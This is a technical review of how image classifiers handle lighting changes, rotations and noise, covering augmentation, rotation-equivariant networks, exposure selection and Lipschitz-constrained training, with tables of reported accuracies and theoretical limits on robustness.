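Data augmentation randomly alters each training picture and keeps its label. For lighting, it changes the brightness, contrast or hue by a random amount, and for rotation, it turns the picture by a random angle. The network sees a different version of the picture each time, so it can reach a low training loss only by classifying pictures correctly across the whole range of changes. Augmentation adds little computation, because altering a picture takes far less than a training step.

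The main drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. Training on random rotations and shifts lowered the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50 on upright pictures by ten points. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, trained ConvNeXt from scratch on nine datasets of 3,300 to 262,000 pictures. Training with rotations of up to 30 degrees lowered accuracy on unrotated pictures by 2.0 points on average, and training with random quarter turns lowered it by 7.7. With quarter turns, only one training picture in four is upright, so the network trains on fewer pictures like those in the test. On the three largest datasets, quarter turns lowered accuracy by about a point or less, which suggests that more data makes up for this.

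Strong distortions can also make a picture unrecognisable. AugMix, a method from 2019, limits this by blending. It passes copies of a picture through short random chains of operations, such as a rotation followed by a reduction in the number of brightness levels, and mixes the results with the original:

mixed picture = m · original + (1 − m) · (w₁ · copy 1 + w₂ · copy 2 + w₃ · copy 3)

Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are random weights that add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1.

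AugMix adds a consistency loss, which penalises the network if its probabilities differ between the original image and two mixed versions of it. The loss averages the three sets of probabilities and measures how far each set is from that average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If there are two classes and the network gives the correct one 90% on the original and 60% on both mixed versions, the loss is about 0.054. It would be zero if all three agreed. A network that gave every image the same probabilities would also have zero loss, so training still needs the ordinary loss on the labels. The consistency loss reduces the output's slope only along the changes sampled in training, whereas Jacobian penalties are meant to limit it in every direction.

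Training with AugMix and DeepAugment together helped a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C but not on real camera photographs. The experiment didn't test AugMix alone. Training on stylised pictures, which removes texture as a clue to the class, helped with most corruptions but not with brightness.

### Learning what dusk or snow looks like

No simple formula turns a sunny street into a snowy one. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) describes how to learn such changes from examples. The method needs two collections of pictures, such as dim and bright ones, but no pairs that show the same scene in both conditions. An image-translation network called MUNIT learns to separate a picture's content from its conditions and to redraw the content under new ones. This gives a function G(x, δ), in which δ is a short list of numbers that sets the conditions. The classifier then trains to minimise

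average over pictures of [ maximum over δ of loss(G(x, δ), correct label) ]

This is adversarial training, except that the adversary chooses the lighting or weather instead of changing each pixel separately.

Finding the exact maximum is too hard, so the paper proposes three approximations. The first tries several random values of δ and trains on those with the highest loss. The second follows the slope of the loss to find a harmful δ. The third trains on random values of δ without searching for the worst. For rotation, the formula for G is known, and Engstrom and colleagues used the first approximation when they trained on the worst of ten random settings.

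Results for brightness depend on the approximation used. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes an experiment on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, that went from medium brightness to all brightness levels. Two of the three methods beat the baselines by up to 10%, but the third fell about 10% behind. The approach also relies on the translation network G preserving the content. If G turns a 3 into an 8 while darkening it, the classifier trains on a wrong label.

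### Why the gains transfer poorly

Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values. Training on brightness offsets pushes the weights toward a sum of zero, which cancels any offset. But this is only one constraint on 150,528 weights, so the score can still respond to most other changes. A shadow over the left half of the picture still changes the score unless the weights for that half also add up to zero, and halving the contrast still halves the score.

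Real networks learn more complicated corrections, but their gains can be just as narrow. For example, Engstrom and colleagues' network classified rotated pictures much more accurately when the gaps left by rotation were filled the same way as in training.

Digital augmentation has another limit when a classifier must handle real lighting. Baek and colleagues point out that light and sensor settings determine the electrical signal the camera turns into a picture, and that later processing can only use what this signal contains. Adding real photographs to the training data avoids this limit, and it helped in their fine-tuning experiment.

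### Blurring before downsampling

Low-pass filtering targets aliasing, in which downsampling turns fine detail into a false coarse pattern. Before a layer discards every second position, it replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, for example with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. On a row of 224 positions, this filter multiplies the strength of a wave with c cycles by

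(1 + cos(2πc / 224)) / 2

Stripes with 100 cycles, which would otherwise appear as false stripes with 12 cycles, drop to 3% of their strength, while real stripes with 12 cycles keep 97%.

The filter works less well near 56 cycles, the most the next layer can represent. A wave of 60 cycles keeps 44% of its strength and still becomes a false pattern, while a wave of 40 cycles keeps only 72%, although the next layer could have represented it correctly. A wider filter, with weights in the ratio 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, reduces the 60-cycle wave to 20% of its original strength but also reduces the 40-cycle wave to 51%.

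The measured benefit of blurring is modest, and in Gruver and colleagues' tests, more data or better training often helped more. Blurring also suits vision transformers poorly. To fully prevent aliasing in the patch embedding, a filter would have to remove all detail above 7 cycles per row. Without the blur, the embedding can keep that detail because it maps the 768 values in each patch to 768 token values.

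### Building quarter turns into the network

A rotation-equivariant CNN applies every learned filter in four orientations. Suppose an edge filter gives the responses 5, 1, 0 and 1 at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. After a quarter turn of the picture, the same numbers appear in shifted order, as 1, 5, 1 and 0. Later layers combine the four responses using weights that depend only on the difference between orientations, so their outputs shift in the same way. The four orientations share their weights, so the network needs fewer weights. The shift is exact only for quarter turns, because they need no interpolation.

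An equivariant network can still change its answer when an image is rotated. If the last layer adds up the responses for the four orientations, the sum stays the same after a quarter turn and the output is invariant, but if the layer has a separate weight for each orientation, the output can differ. Hölzl and colleagues built an equivariant ConvNeXt with separate weights, and it kept its prediction after a quarter turn for only 69% of images, compared with 66% for an ordinary ConvNeXt and 90% for an ordinary ConvNeXt trained on quarter turns. An equivariant network therefore also needs an invariant last layer to give a stable answer.

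*Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between augmentation and built-in equivariance. It tests VMamba, which is neither a CNN nor a vision transformer. VMamba cuts a picture into patches, but instead of using attention, it processes them in sequence along four scanning paths and updates a running summary at each step. Rotating the picture changes the order of the patches. The equivariant version makes the four paths rotated copies of one another and averages over the four orientations at the end, so quarter turns don't change its class scores.

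They trained both networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 130,000 training pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Rotations in training | Standard, upright | Standard, 90° | Standard, 180° | Standard, 270° | Equivariant, all four orientations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.96 | 76.44 | 74.86 | 76.84 | 88.54 |
| Up to 30° | 87.80 | 77.82 | 75.72 | 76.96 | 88.58 |
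| Up to 120° | 86.52 | 84.20 | 79.12 | 83.28 | 88.44 |
| Up to 180° | 86.50 | 85.34 | 85.18 | 85.00 | 88.48 |

Training the standard VMamba on pictures rotated to every angle recovers most of the accuracy it loses on rotated pictures, but lowers its accuracy on upright ones from 87.96% to 86.50%. The equivariant version is equally accurate in all four orientations, scoring between 88.44% and 88.58% depending on the augmentation. Without rotations in training, it beats the standard network on upright pictures by 0.6 points, or 29 of the 5,000 test pictures, which could be chance. In the other three orientations, it leads by at least 3 points, whichever augmentation the standard network was trained with.

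The table also shows that the gains were larger at angles within the training range. Training with rotations of up to 120 degrees, a range that includes 90 degrees but not 180, raised accuracy by about 8 points at 90 degrees and by 4 at 180. Training with rotations of up to 30 degrees raised it by about 1 point at either angle.

Running any network on four rotated copies of the picture and averaging the outputs also makes it invariant to quarter turns. When Zhao and colleagues did this with a VMamba narrow enough to keep the total computation about equal, it reached 84.5% accuracy, 4 points below the equivariant version. The equivariant version has a third as many weights as the standard one but runs about 1.2 times slower. In tests at 15-degree steps, it was also more accurate at angles between quarter turns, where equivariance isn't guaranteed.

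### The nearest results for CNNs and vision transformers

The closest results for CNNs and vision transformers mostly concern unrotated pictures. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes a ViT equivariant to quarter turns and reflections. The ViT's patch embedding applies each filter in every orientation, and patches that swap places under a quarter turn share a position encoding. With quarter turns alone, a 14 × 14 grid has 49 different encodings instead of 196. *REViT* (2026) combines equivariance with convolution-based attention and tests it on rotated handwritten digits.

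| Network | Test pictures | Standard (%) | With rotation augmentation (%) | Equivariant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt (CNN) | nine datasets, unrotated | 57.3 | 49.5 | 67.5 |
| CvT-13 (transformer with convolutions) | same nine datasets | 55.8 | – | 66.3 |
| ViT-S | ImageNet, unrotated | 78.2 | – | 78.7 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, unrotated | 77.2 | – | 80.3 |
| ViT | rotated digits | 81.3 | 91.7 | 98.7 |

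The first two rows are from Hölzl and colleagues and cover networks trained from scratch. The large gains depend on training data being scarce. When both versions of ConvNeXt were pretrained on ImageNet, the equivariant one was 2.8 points less accurate on average. For networks trained from scratch, the break-even point is about 267,000 images, estimated from a line fitted to the nine datasets.

The 3-point gain for ViT-B may also come partly from having fewer weights to overfit. The standard ViT-B scored below the smaller ViT-S, which suggests that the training recipe suited it badly. Fu and colleagues report that DeiT-B, which has essentially the same design but a different training recipe, reaches 81.8% without equivariance.

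Findings differ on which pictures benefit most. Zhao and colleagues found larger gains in labelling regions of aerial and medical pictures than of everyday scenes, and suggest this is because the former have no natural upright. But they trained the aerial and medical networks from scratch and started the others from pre-trained weights, so a shortage of data could explain the difference. Hölzl and colleagues found that ConvNeXt gained least on tissue slides, which have no upright but formed the largest dataset in their tests.

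A network with fewer weights can still run more slowly. The equivariant ConvNeXt has a sixth as many weights as the original and does 37% less arithmetic, but its first implementation classified images at less than half the speed. Hölzl and colleagues closed the speed gap by reorganising the computation.

### Turning the picture upright first

Pose standardisation leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a network in front of it that estimates the picture's angle. Software then rotates the picture back by that angle and passes it to the classifier. If the added network is equivariant, tilting the picture by 10 degrees adds 10 degrees to the estimate, and the classifier receives nearly the same picture as before, with small differences caused by interpolation and missing corners.

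The classifier can be any existing network, but it now depends on the angle estimate. If the estimate is 15 degrees off, the classifier receives a picture tilted by 15 degrees. Some objects, such as a ball or a plate seen from above, have no clear upright. Two angles can then be almost equally likely, and a tiny change in the pixels can switch the estimate from one to the other. If the classifier gives different outputs for the two poses, the final output jumps, so the combined system may have no finite Lipschitz constant even if both networks do.

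*Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) compares this approach with a method that makes a pre-trained network approximately equivariant, to a degree the user can adjust. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on ImageNet, the adjustable method had the best accuracy and the smallest change in output with every network tested. It generally did worse with larger ranges of angles.

The equivalent for lighting is to correct the picture's colour and contrast before classifying it, which raised CLIP's accuracy in the tests described earlier. Correction can't restore detail the camera never recorded, so the remaining option in that case is to take a better photograph.

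### Choosing the exposure for the classifier

Lens, a method that Baek and colleagues introduced with ImageNet-ES Diverse, chooses the exposure for the classifier, whereas automatic exposure is designed to make pictures look good to people. The camera photographs the scene at several combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. The classifier processes all the photographs, and Lens keeps the one with the highest softmax probability for any class. Lens needs no labels or training.

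| Accuracy (%) | Screen, automatic | Screen, Lens | Prints, automatic | Prints, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 32 | 79 | 18 | 43 |
| EfficientNet-B3 (CNN) | 62 | 84 | 34 | 56 |
| SwinV2-B (transformer) | 60 | 85 | 31 | 55 |
| DINOv2-g (ViT) | 84 | 93 | 63 | 83 |

EfficientNet-B3 (12 million weights) with Lens beats OpenCLIP-h (632 million weights) with automatic exposure. In the screen tests, though, each network did slightly better with its best single setting (80% for ResNet-50) than with Lens choosing a setting for each scene. Finding the best single setting requires labelled photographs. Lens should be more useful when the lighting changes and no single setting suits every scene.

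Taking all 27 photographs is slow, at 2.4 seconds. Using only the 18 quickest settings cuts this to 0.16 seconds, and ResNet-18's accuracy on the screen stays at 74%. On the prints, its accuracy falls from 35% to 25%, presumably because fast shutter speeds make the photographs too dark.

Choosing a photograph by the classifier's confidence can also select the wrong one. If the classifier gives a wrong label 99% confidence on an overexposed photograph and the right label 80% on a good one, Lens keeps the overexposed photograph. Im and colleagues therefore select photographs whose internal features, at each layer of CLIP, have a mean and variance close to those of ordinary ImageNet photographs. They keep several photographs, make altered copies of each, discard the least certain predictions and choose the label by a vote among the rest.

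This raised the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 on the screen photographs to 88%, compared with 82% for Lens and 49% for automatic exposure. On the prints it reached 67%, compared with 61% and 38%. With six exposures instead of 27, it scored 87% on the screen photographs and 64% on the prints. The method changes both the selection rule and the number of photographs used, so these results don't show how much each change contributes. It suits fixed cameras and still scenes, since a moving object would be in a different place in each photograph.

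### When the change carries the answer

All these methods assume that the altered picture should keep the same label, or that the removed information is irrelevant. The first assumption fails on a seven-segment display, where a 9 is exactly an upside-down 6. A network that is invariant to half turns must give both the same label, so if all ten digits are equally common, it misclassifies at least 10% of them. The equivariant network in *REViT* had an error of only 1.3% on rotated handwritten digits, so handwritten 6s and 9s must usually differ in more than orientation.

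Colour and brightness can also determine the correct label. If redness distinguishes inflamed skin from healthy skin, random hue shifts with unchanged labels train the network to ignore that symptom. Brightness offsets have the same effect if the diagnosis depends on how dark an area is.

Rotation invariance can lower accuracy even when rotating an image never changes its label. On SUN397, a set of scene photographs, Hölzl and colleagues' equivariant ConvNeXt scored 38.5% when its last layer could use orientation and 27.7% when they made its output invariant. The ordinary ConvNeXt scored 35.8%. An invariant network can't use the fact that sky is usually above ground. Across all nine datasets, invariance lowered the equivariant network's accuracy by an average of 5.0 points.

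In the same study, averaging a trained last layer's separate weights for the four orientations lowered accuracy by 9.2 points in networks trained from scratch and by 4.9 points in pre-trained ones. These drops probably overstate how much orientation contributes to accuracy, because the networks could not adapt to the averaged weights.

Some pictures, such as tissue slides, have no right way up, so a classifier loses little by ignoring rotation. On the tissue slides, the invariant version scored only 0.6 points below the one that could use orientation, and it still beat the ordinary ConvNeXt. *Equi-ViT* (2026) likewise reports steady accuracy across rotation angles for an equivariant vision transformer on pathology pictures. For photographs from a camera that may tilt by a few degrees, invariance over that small range removes the unwanted sensitivity and still lets the network tell up from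 down.

The gains below come from different networks and tests, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Method | Target | Measured gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on rotations up to 180° | rotation | VMamba at 90°: 76.4% to 85.3% | 1.5 points on upright pictures |
| Training on the worst of ten random settings | rotation and shift | ResNet-50 at the worst angle: 45.0% to 61.1% | ten trial settings per training picture |
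| AugMix with DeepAugment | digital corruptions | ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C: almost 6 points | about 1 point on camera photographs |
| Stylised training pictures | reliance on texture | ResNet-50's mean corruption error: 76.7 to 69.3 | a stylised copy of the training set |
| Learned models of variation | brightness, weather | up to 10% on SVHN for two of three methods | training an image translator; the third method lost about 10% |
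| Blurring before downsampling | small shifts | often less than from more data or a larger network | some genuine fine detail |
| Equivariant network with invariant output | quarter turns | VMamba at 90°: 76.4% to 88.5% | 1.2 times slower; loses orientation as a clue |
| Pose standardisation | rotation | no comparable figure | an extra network, whose errors tilt the picture |
| Lens | exposure | ResNet-50 on screen photographs: 32% to 79% | 0.16 to 2.4 seconds of capture |
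| Several exposures and a vote | exposure | CLIP on screen photographs: 49% to 88% | up to 2.4 seconds of capture; a still scene |

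## Does training for a small Lipschitz constant protect against these perturbations?

Training can make a classifier's Lipschitz constant small enough to prove that no change below a certain pixel distance alters its prediction, but that distance is too short to cover most lighting changes and rotations. The best such network is correct and certified within a radius of 36/255 on 81.7% of CIFAR-10 test pictures, yet brightening every pixel by one step out of 255 moves a picture further than that. Random noise is a partial exception, because it rarely points in the direction that changes the classifier's output most.

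### Layers that don't stretch

If no layer stretches distances, the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Spectral normalisation achieves this by dividing each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value. For example, singular values of 10, 5 and 0.1 become 1, 0.5 and 0.01. The layer then shrinks most differences between inputs, and ten layers that each halve a difference reduce it to about a thousandth. Margins can shrink in the same way, which makes the certified radii tiny.

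An orthogonal layer avoids this because all its singular values are 1, so it preserves every distance. One way to train such a layer is to add a penalty to the loss:

(β / 2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²_F

For a square weight matrix W, the penalty is zero only if W is orthogonal. With the right step size, each step of gradient descent on the penalty alone changes every singular value s to s · (3 − s²) / 2, so a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999 over four steps. Real training also has to reduce the classification loss, so the layers become only approximately orthogonal.

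Brau and colleagues describe two alternatives that keep the layers orthogonal throughout training. The first computes the weight matrix W from an unconstrained matrix θ, for example as W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ. In a 2 × 2 layer, this W is a rotation of the plane, and training only chooses the angle. In the second, the optimiser moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another.

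Convolutions are harder to constrain. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single feature map, with wraparound at the borders, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the map. Their network, LipNeXt, which is neither a CNN nor a vision transformer, therefore replaces convolution with shifts. Each block mixes the feature maps with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of the mixed maps by one position in various directions and undoes the mixing. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of some of the results.

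The absolute value replaces ReLU because ReLU wastes part of the allowed slope. Suppose a network has to compute |x| using layers of norm 1. The first layer turns x into (x, −x)/√2. ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, and a second layer that adds the entries and divides by √2 returns |x|/2. The slope is half of what the constraint allows, so the margin and the certified radius are also halved. If the network sorts the two entries instead, a second layer that subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2 returns exactly |x|.

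In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) objected to bounds computed from layer norms, and later designs address part of their objection. Even a ReLU layer can compute |x| if it has a shortcut, since x + 2 · ReLU(−x) equals |x|. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks with shortcuts and a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with the same constant on a bounded region. They know of no such result for several outputs, which a classifier needs.

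### Training for wide margins

A network that gives every picture the same scores has a Lipschitz constant of zero and is useless, so training also has to produce margins. The most direct loss is

max(0, √2 · L · ε − margin)

where ε is the radius that the developer wants. The loss reaches zero once the picture has a certificate of that radius.

Another option is to divide the logits by a temperature before softmax. With two classes, a margin of 0.2 and a temperature of 0.01, the correct class gets a probability of almost 100%, so training concentrates on pictures that the network still gets wrong. At a temperature of 1, the same margin gives only 55%, so training keeps widening the margin. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses the temperature to choose how much accuracy a network gives up for robustness.

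Brau and colleagues plot the effect around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but moving the image about 0.07 towards the decision boundary reduces it to zero. For a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, a margin of 0.34 is enough to certify a radius of about 0.24.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compares two fully connected networks that each classify about 45% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. These bounds use root-mean-square distance. In Euclidean distance, they are about 0.9 and 435. On 2,000 test pictures, the network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as attacks grew stronger. It gave the correct class a lower probability on clean pictures, but that probability fell slowly under attack, while the other network's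 fell sharply. The networks were also trained with different optimisers, so the bound may not explain the whole difference, and 45% is far below what a good CNN achieves on CIFAR-10.

### Current records

LipNeXt appears to hold the records for deterministic certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and with a certificate of the stated radius. The last column gives the largest uniform brightness offset that each radius covers, assuming ImageNet pictures of 224 × 224 pixels.

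| Test set | Radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Offset covered, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 92.7 | 68.6 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 | 1.95 |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 | 0.66 |

The CIFAR-10 network has 512 million weights and was trained partly on artificially generated pictures. The two ImageNet rows come from separate networks with 2 billion weights, each trained for a different radius. BRONet, the best convolutional network in the comparison, has a certified accuracy of 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and 40.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255.

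On ImageNet, neither radius covers a whole step of brightness, and on CIFAR-10 the largest radius covers one step but not two. Rotating the black-and-white picture with a single edge by about 0.03 degrees produces a pixel distance of 1 from the original.

### Is the loss of accuracy avoidable?

Training LipNeXt for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowers its clean accuracy on ImageNet by 16 points. Even the more accurate version scores well below an ordinary ResNet-50, which reaches about 76%. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is avoidable.

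Béthune and colleagues showed that dividing a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant leaves every prediction unchanged, so networks with a constant of 1 can classify as well as any others. Any loss of accuracy must come from demanding wide margins, or from the particular layers and training methods that people use to get them.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that image classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and locally smooth. A simple construction shows why this separation is enough. Let d_A and d_B be the distances from a picture to the nearest picture of class A and of class B, and use −d_A and −d_B as the logits. Each logit changes by at most the distance the picture moves. For a picture in class A, d_A is zero, so if the two classes are at least 2r apart, the margin between the logits is at least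 2r. Moving the picture by less than r therefore cannot change its predicted class.

For a radius of 36/255, pictures of different classes must be at least 0.28 apart. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, that is less than a fifth of a brightness step per value. Apart from near-duplicates with conflicting labels, photographs should meet this condition easily, so the distance between classes doesn't explain why LipNeXt reaches only 57% at this radius. But the construction requires every picture that could ever occur, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million, so an accurate, smooth classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn from the available data.

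Some of the accuracy lost in Lipschitz training comes from limited model size and training data. On 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made LipNeXt four times as wide, which raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers didn't help. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so closing the gap with data alone would take many times more of it.

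A brightness offset of 0.1 moves an image a distance of 38.8. Replacing one object with another can change a photograph's class over a shorter distance, so the argument from separated classes fails at this radius. The loss of accuracy therefore looks avoidable in principle at the radii that researchers certify now, but unavoidable for some photographs at the radii needed to cover lighting changes.

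### Penalties that lower the slope without proving it

A Jacobian penalty adds λ · ‖J‖²_F to the loss for each training picture, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the input pixels and λ sets the penalty's strength. Computing J in full for 1,000 classes is slow, but a random projection gives an estimate of ‖J‖²_F. One backward pass computes Jᵀu for a random unit vector u in logit space, and the number of classes times ‖Jᵀu‖² equals ‖J‖²_F on average.

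This penalty suits random noise particularly well because ‖J‖_F also determines how far weak noise typically moves the logits. But it acts only at the training images and does not certify robustness.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, add noise to training pictures and penalise the network whenever its output moves by more than L times the change in the input. On handwritten digits, their best model kept about 52.9% accuracy under an iterative attack of strength 0.20, while the accuracy of all the unconstrained models essentially collapsed. They call this robustness empirical because checking sampled noise doesn't enforce the constraint for every possible input. Such results can also overstate robustness. Khan and colleagues cite a test of 49 defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, which found lower accuracy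 than the original papers reported for all but one, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them.

### Constraining transformers

LipsFormer, a transformer that Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, designed for stable training, makes four changes:

- Its normalisation subtracts each token's mean but doesn't divide by the spread.
- Attention first scales queries, keys and values to a length of about 1, so the scores can't grow with the length of the tokens.
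- The network multiplies the output of each step by a small factor, such as 0.1, before the shortcut adds it to the input.
- Training starts from weights scaled by their largest singular value.

The third change greatly lowers the bound. The base ViT has 24 steps with shortcuts. If each step had a constant of 1, the factor of 0.1 would lower their combined bound from 2²⁴, or about 17 million, to 1.1²⁴, or about 10.

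A LipsFormer based on Swin reaches 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, but Qi and colleagues enforce the Lipschitz constraint only at the start of training, so the result doesn't show that an accurate transformer can have a small Lipschitz constant. Their bound for attention can also be large because it contains 1/√ε, where ε prevents division by zero when attention scales the vectors. For 49 tokens, with ε = 10⁻⁶ and all other factors equal to 1, the bound for one attention head is about 5 million. Newhouse and colleagues add that the official code appears to set ε to zero, which may make a bound impossible.

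JaSMin, the penalty that Yudin and colleagues derived from their attention bound, reduces the slope of softmax by pushing each token's attention to be either concentrated or widely spread. They report that it lowers the Jacobian norm of the whole network and improves results under attack on CIFAR and on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. But the bound also depends on the norms of the weight matrices and tokens, so attention can stay steep despite a low penalty if those norms grow during training. Yudin and colleagues also show that the gradient through softmax vanishes at both extremes, so a strong penalty could slow learning.

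Newhouse and colleagues constrain the weights throughout training. After each update, their method reduces singular values near or above a chosen limit and leaves the small ones almost unchanged. They applied such constraints to language transformers with 145 million weights:

| Transformer | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 39.4 | 148,480 |
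| Tightly constrained | below 10 | 21.2 | – |
| Loosely constrained | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.4 | 160 |

The last column gives the largest internal value on one batch of 393,000 tokens. The loosely constrained model stayed far below its theoretical worst case, and its largest value was about 900 times smaller than the unconstrained model's. The constraint changed how the model behaves, but a bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify anything. Multiplying the layer bounds overestimates the Lipschitz constant, so the accuracy lost at a bound of 10 may partly result from the loose formula. These results also come from text, and image classification may need a smaller Lipschitz constant than text does.

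Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) prove in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* that a modified transformer can approximate any single-output function whose Lipschitz constant is 1 in one token when the other tokens are fixed, and finite in the others. A change in lighting alters all the tokens, so the constant of 1 doesn't apply to it. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

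### Noise is easier than brightness

A certified radius is a worst-case limit, so a network with a small constant may withstand much larger changes in harmless directions. Gaussian noise is one example. If the constant is 1, the gap between two logits changes by at most √2 times the pixel distance. Under weak noise with standard deviation σ, to which the network responds almost linearly, the change in the gap has a standard deviation of at most √2 · σ, however many pixels the image has.

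A picture with a margin of 0.2 has a radius of just over 36/255. Noise with σ = 0.05 has a pixel distance of 19.4, about 137 times that radius. But the standard deviation of the margin under this noise is at most 0.07, so a flip to the second-ranked class takes a drop of 2.8 standard deviations, which happens about 0.2% of the time. This estimate is only a guide, because real networks aren't linear and so strong noise can also shift the average margin.

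A brightness offset of 0.05 has the same pixel distance of 19.4. The constraint allows uniform brightness to be the steepest direction, and if it is, the offset could reduce the margin by up to 27. The network may still classify the image correctly, but the small constant doesn't guarantee it.

Hu and colleagues measure only clean and certified accuracy, so LipNeXt's accuracy on rotated, darkened or noisy pictures is unknown. The closest evidence is the earlier results for adversarial training, which also aims at stability against small pixel changes but hardly helped with rotation. Networks trained for a small Lipschitz constant could behave differently, since adversarial training doesn't enforce a bound on that constant.

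### A limit for every classifier

No method of training can make a classifier uniformly stable over the distance that a lighting change covers at high resolution. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, consider all possible n × n pictures with h colour channels and a fixed number of brightness levels. They take any class that contains at most half of these pictures, which excludes at most one class. For every c > 0, the share of the class that is safe from all changes of pixel distance

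√(2 + c · √h · n)

is less than 2e^(−2c²). With c = 2, that share is below 0.07%.

The proof treats pictures as points in a network and links any two that differ in a single value. Adding all the points within about n links of a large set makes the set much larger. If many pictures in a class were safe, the class would also have to contain every picture within about n links of them, which would make it larger than it is.

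A second theorem uses the number of brightness levels. With b bits per value, the distance is c + 2 · √h · n / 2^b, and the share of the class farther than this from every picture with a different label is below 2e^(−c²/2). The table applies both theorems to colour pictures with 256 levels. In each case, more than 99.9% of the class lies within the stated distance of a picture with a different label.

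| Width n | Brightness offset of 0.1 | First theorem, c = 2 | Second theorem, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5.5 | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| 224 | 38.8 | 27.9 | 7.0 |
| 896 | 155 | 55.7 | 16.1 |

The offset's length grows in proportion to n, while the first limit grows only as √n. At 224 pixels, the offset is longer than both limits, and the gap widens with resolution.

The theorem counts every possible array of pixels, nearly all of which look like static. A classifier could be stable around every photograph and unstable almost everywhere else, so Dai and Gifford don't prove that photographs have close neighbours with other labels. The object-replacement example partly addresses this limitation because it concerns realistic pictures.

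Dai and Gifford also give a classifier that comes close to the limit when a change is measured by the number of values altered instead of by pixel distance. It adds up all the values in a picture and assigns class 1 if the total is at least half the maximum, and class 0 otherwise. On 224 × 224 colour pictures, at least 80% of the pictures in class 0 keep their label however an attacker changes 17 of the values. But brightening a picture by a single step adds about 590 to the total, while the totals of random pictures typically lie about 112 from the threshold. Nearly every picture in class 0 therefore changes its label when brightened, even though the classifier's robustness to changes in a few values is near-optimal.

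### Flat in some directions, smooth in the rest

A classifier can ignore a large change in one direction without being stable to equally large changes in every direction. For example, it can ignore uniform brightness shifts by subtracting each picture's mean before the first layer. This never increases the distance between two pictures, so adding it to a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't raise the constant. The network's certificate then covers any brightness shift that doesn't clip pixel values, combined with any other change smaller than the certified radius. However, the classifier can no longer use overall brightness to tell classes apart.

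If a network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, averaging its outputs over rotations of the image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees does not raise the constant, because these rotations only rearrange pixels.

Invariance to contrast, however, conflicts with uniform smoothness. Suppose two photographs of different classes have the same mean grey and are 50 apart. At a tenth of the contrast they are 5 apart, and at a hundredth, 0.5. A classifier that labels both correctly at every contrast has to separate them at ever shorter distances, so no single certified radius can hold at all contrast levels.

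Mean subtraction exactly removes a uniform brightness shift, but no similar step exactly corrects a rotation of a few degrees. A certificate for rotation therefore has to cover the curve that an image traces in pixel space as it rotates, as Super-DeepG's does.
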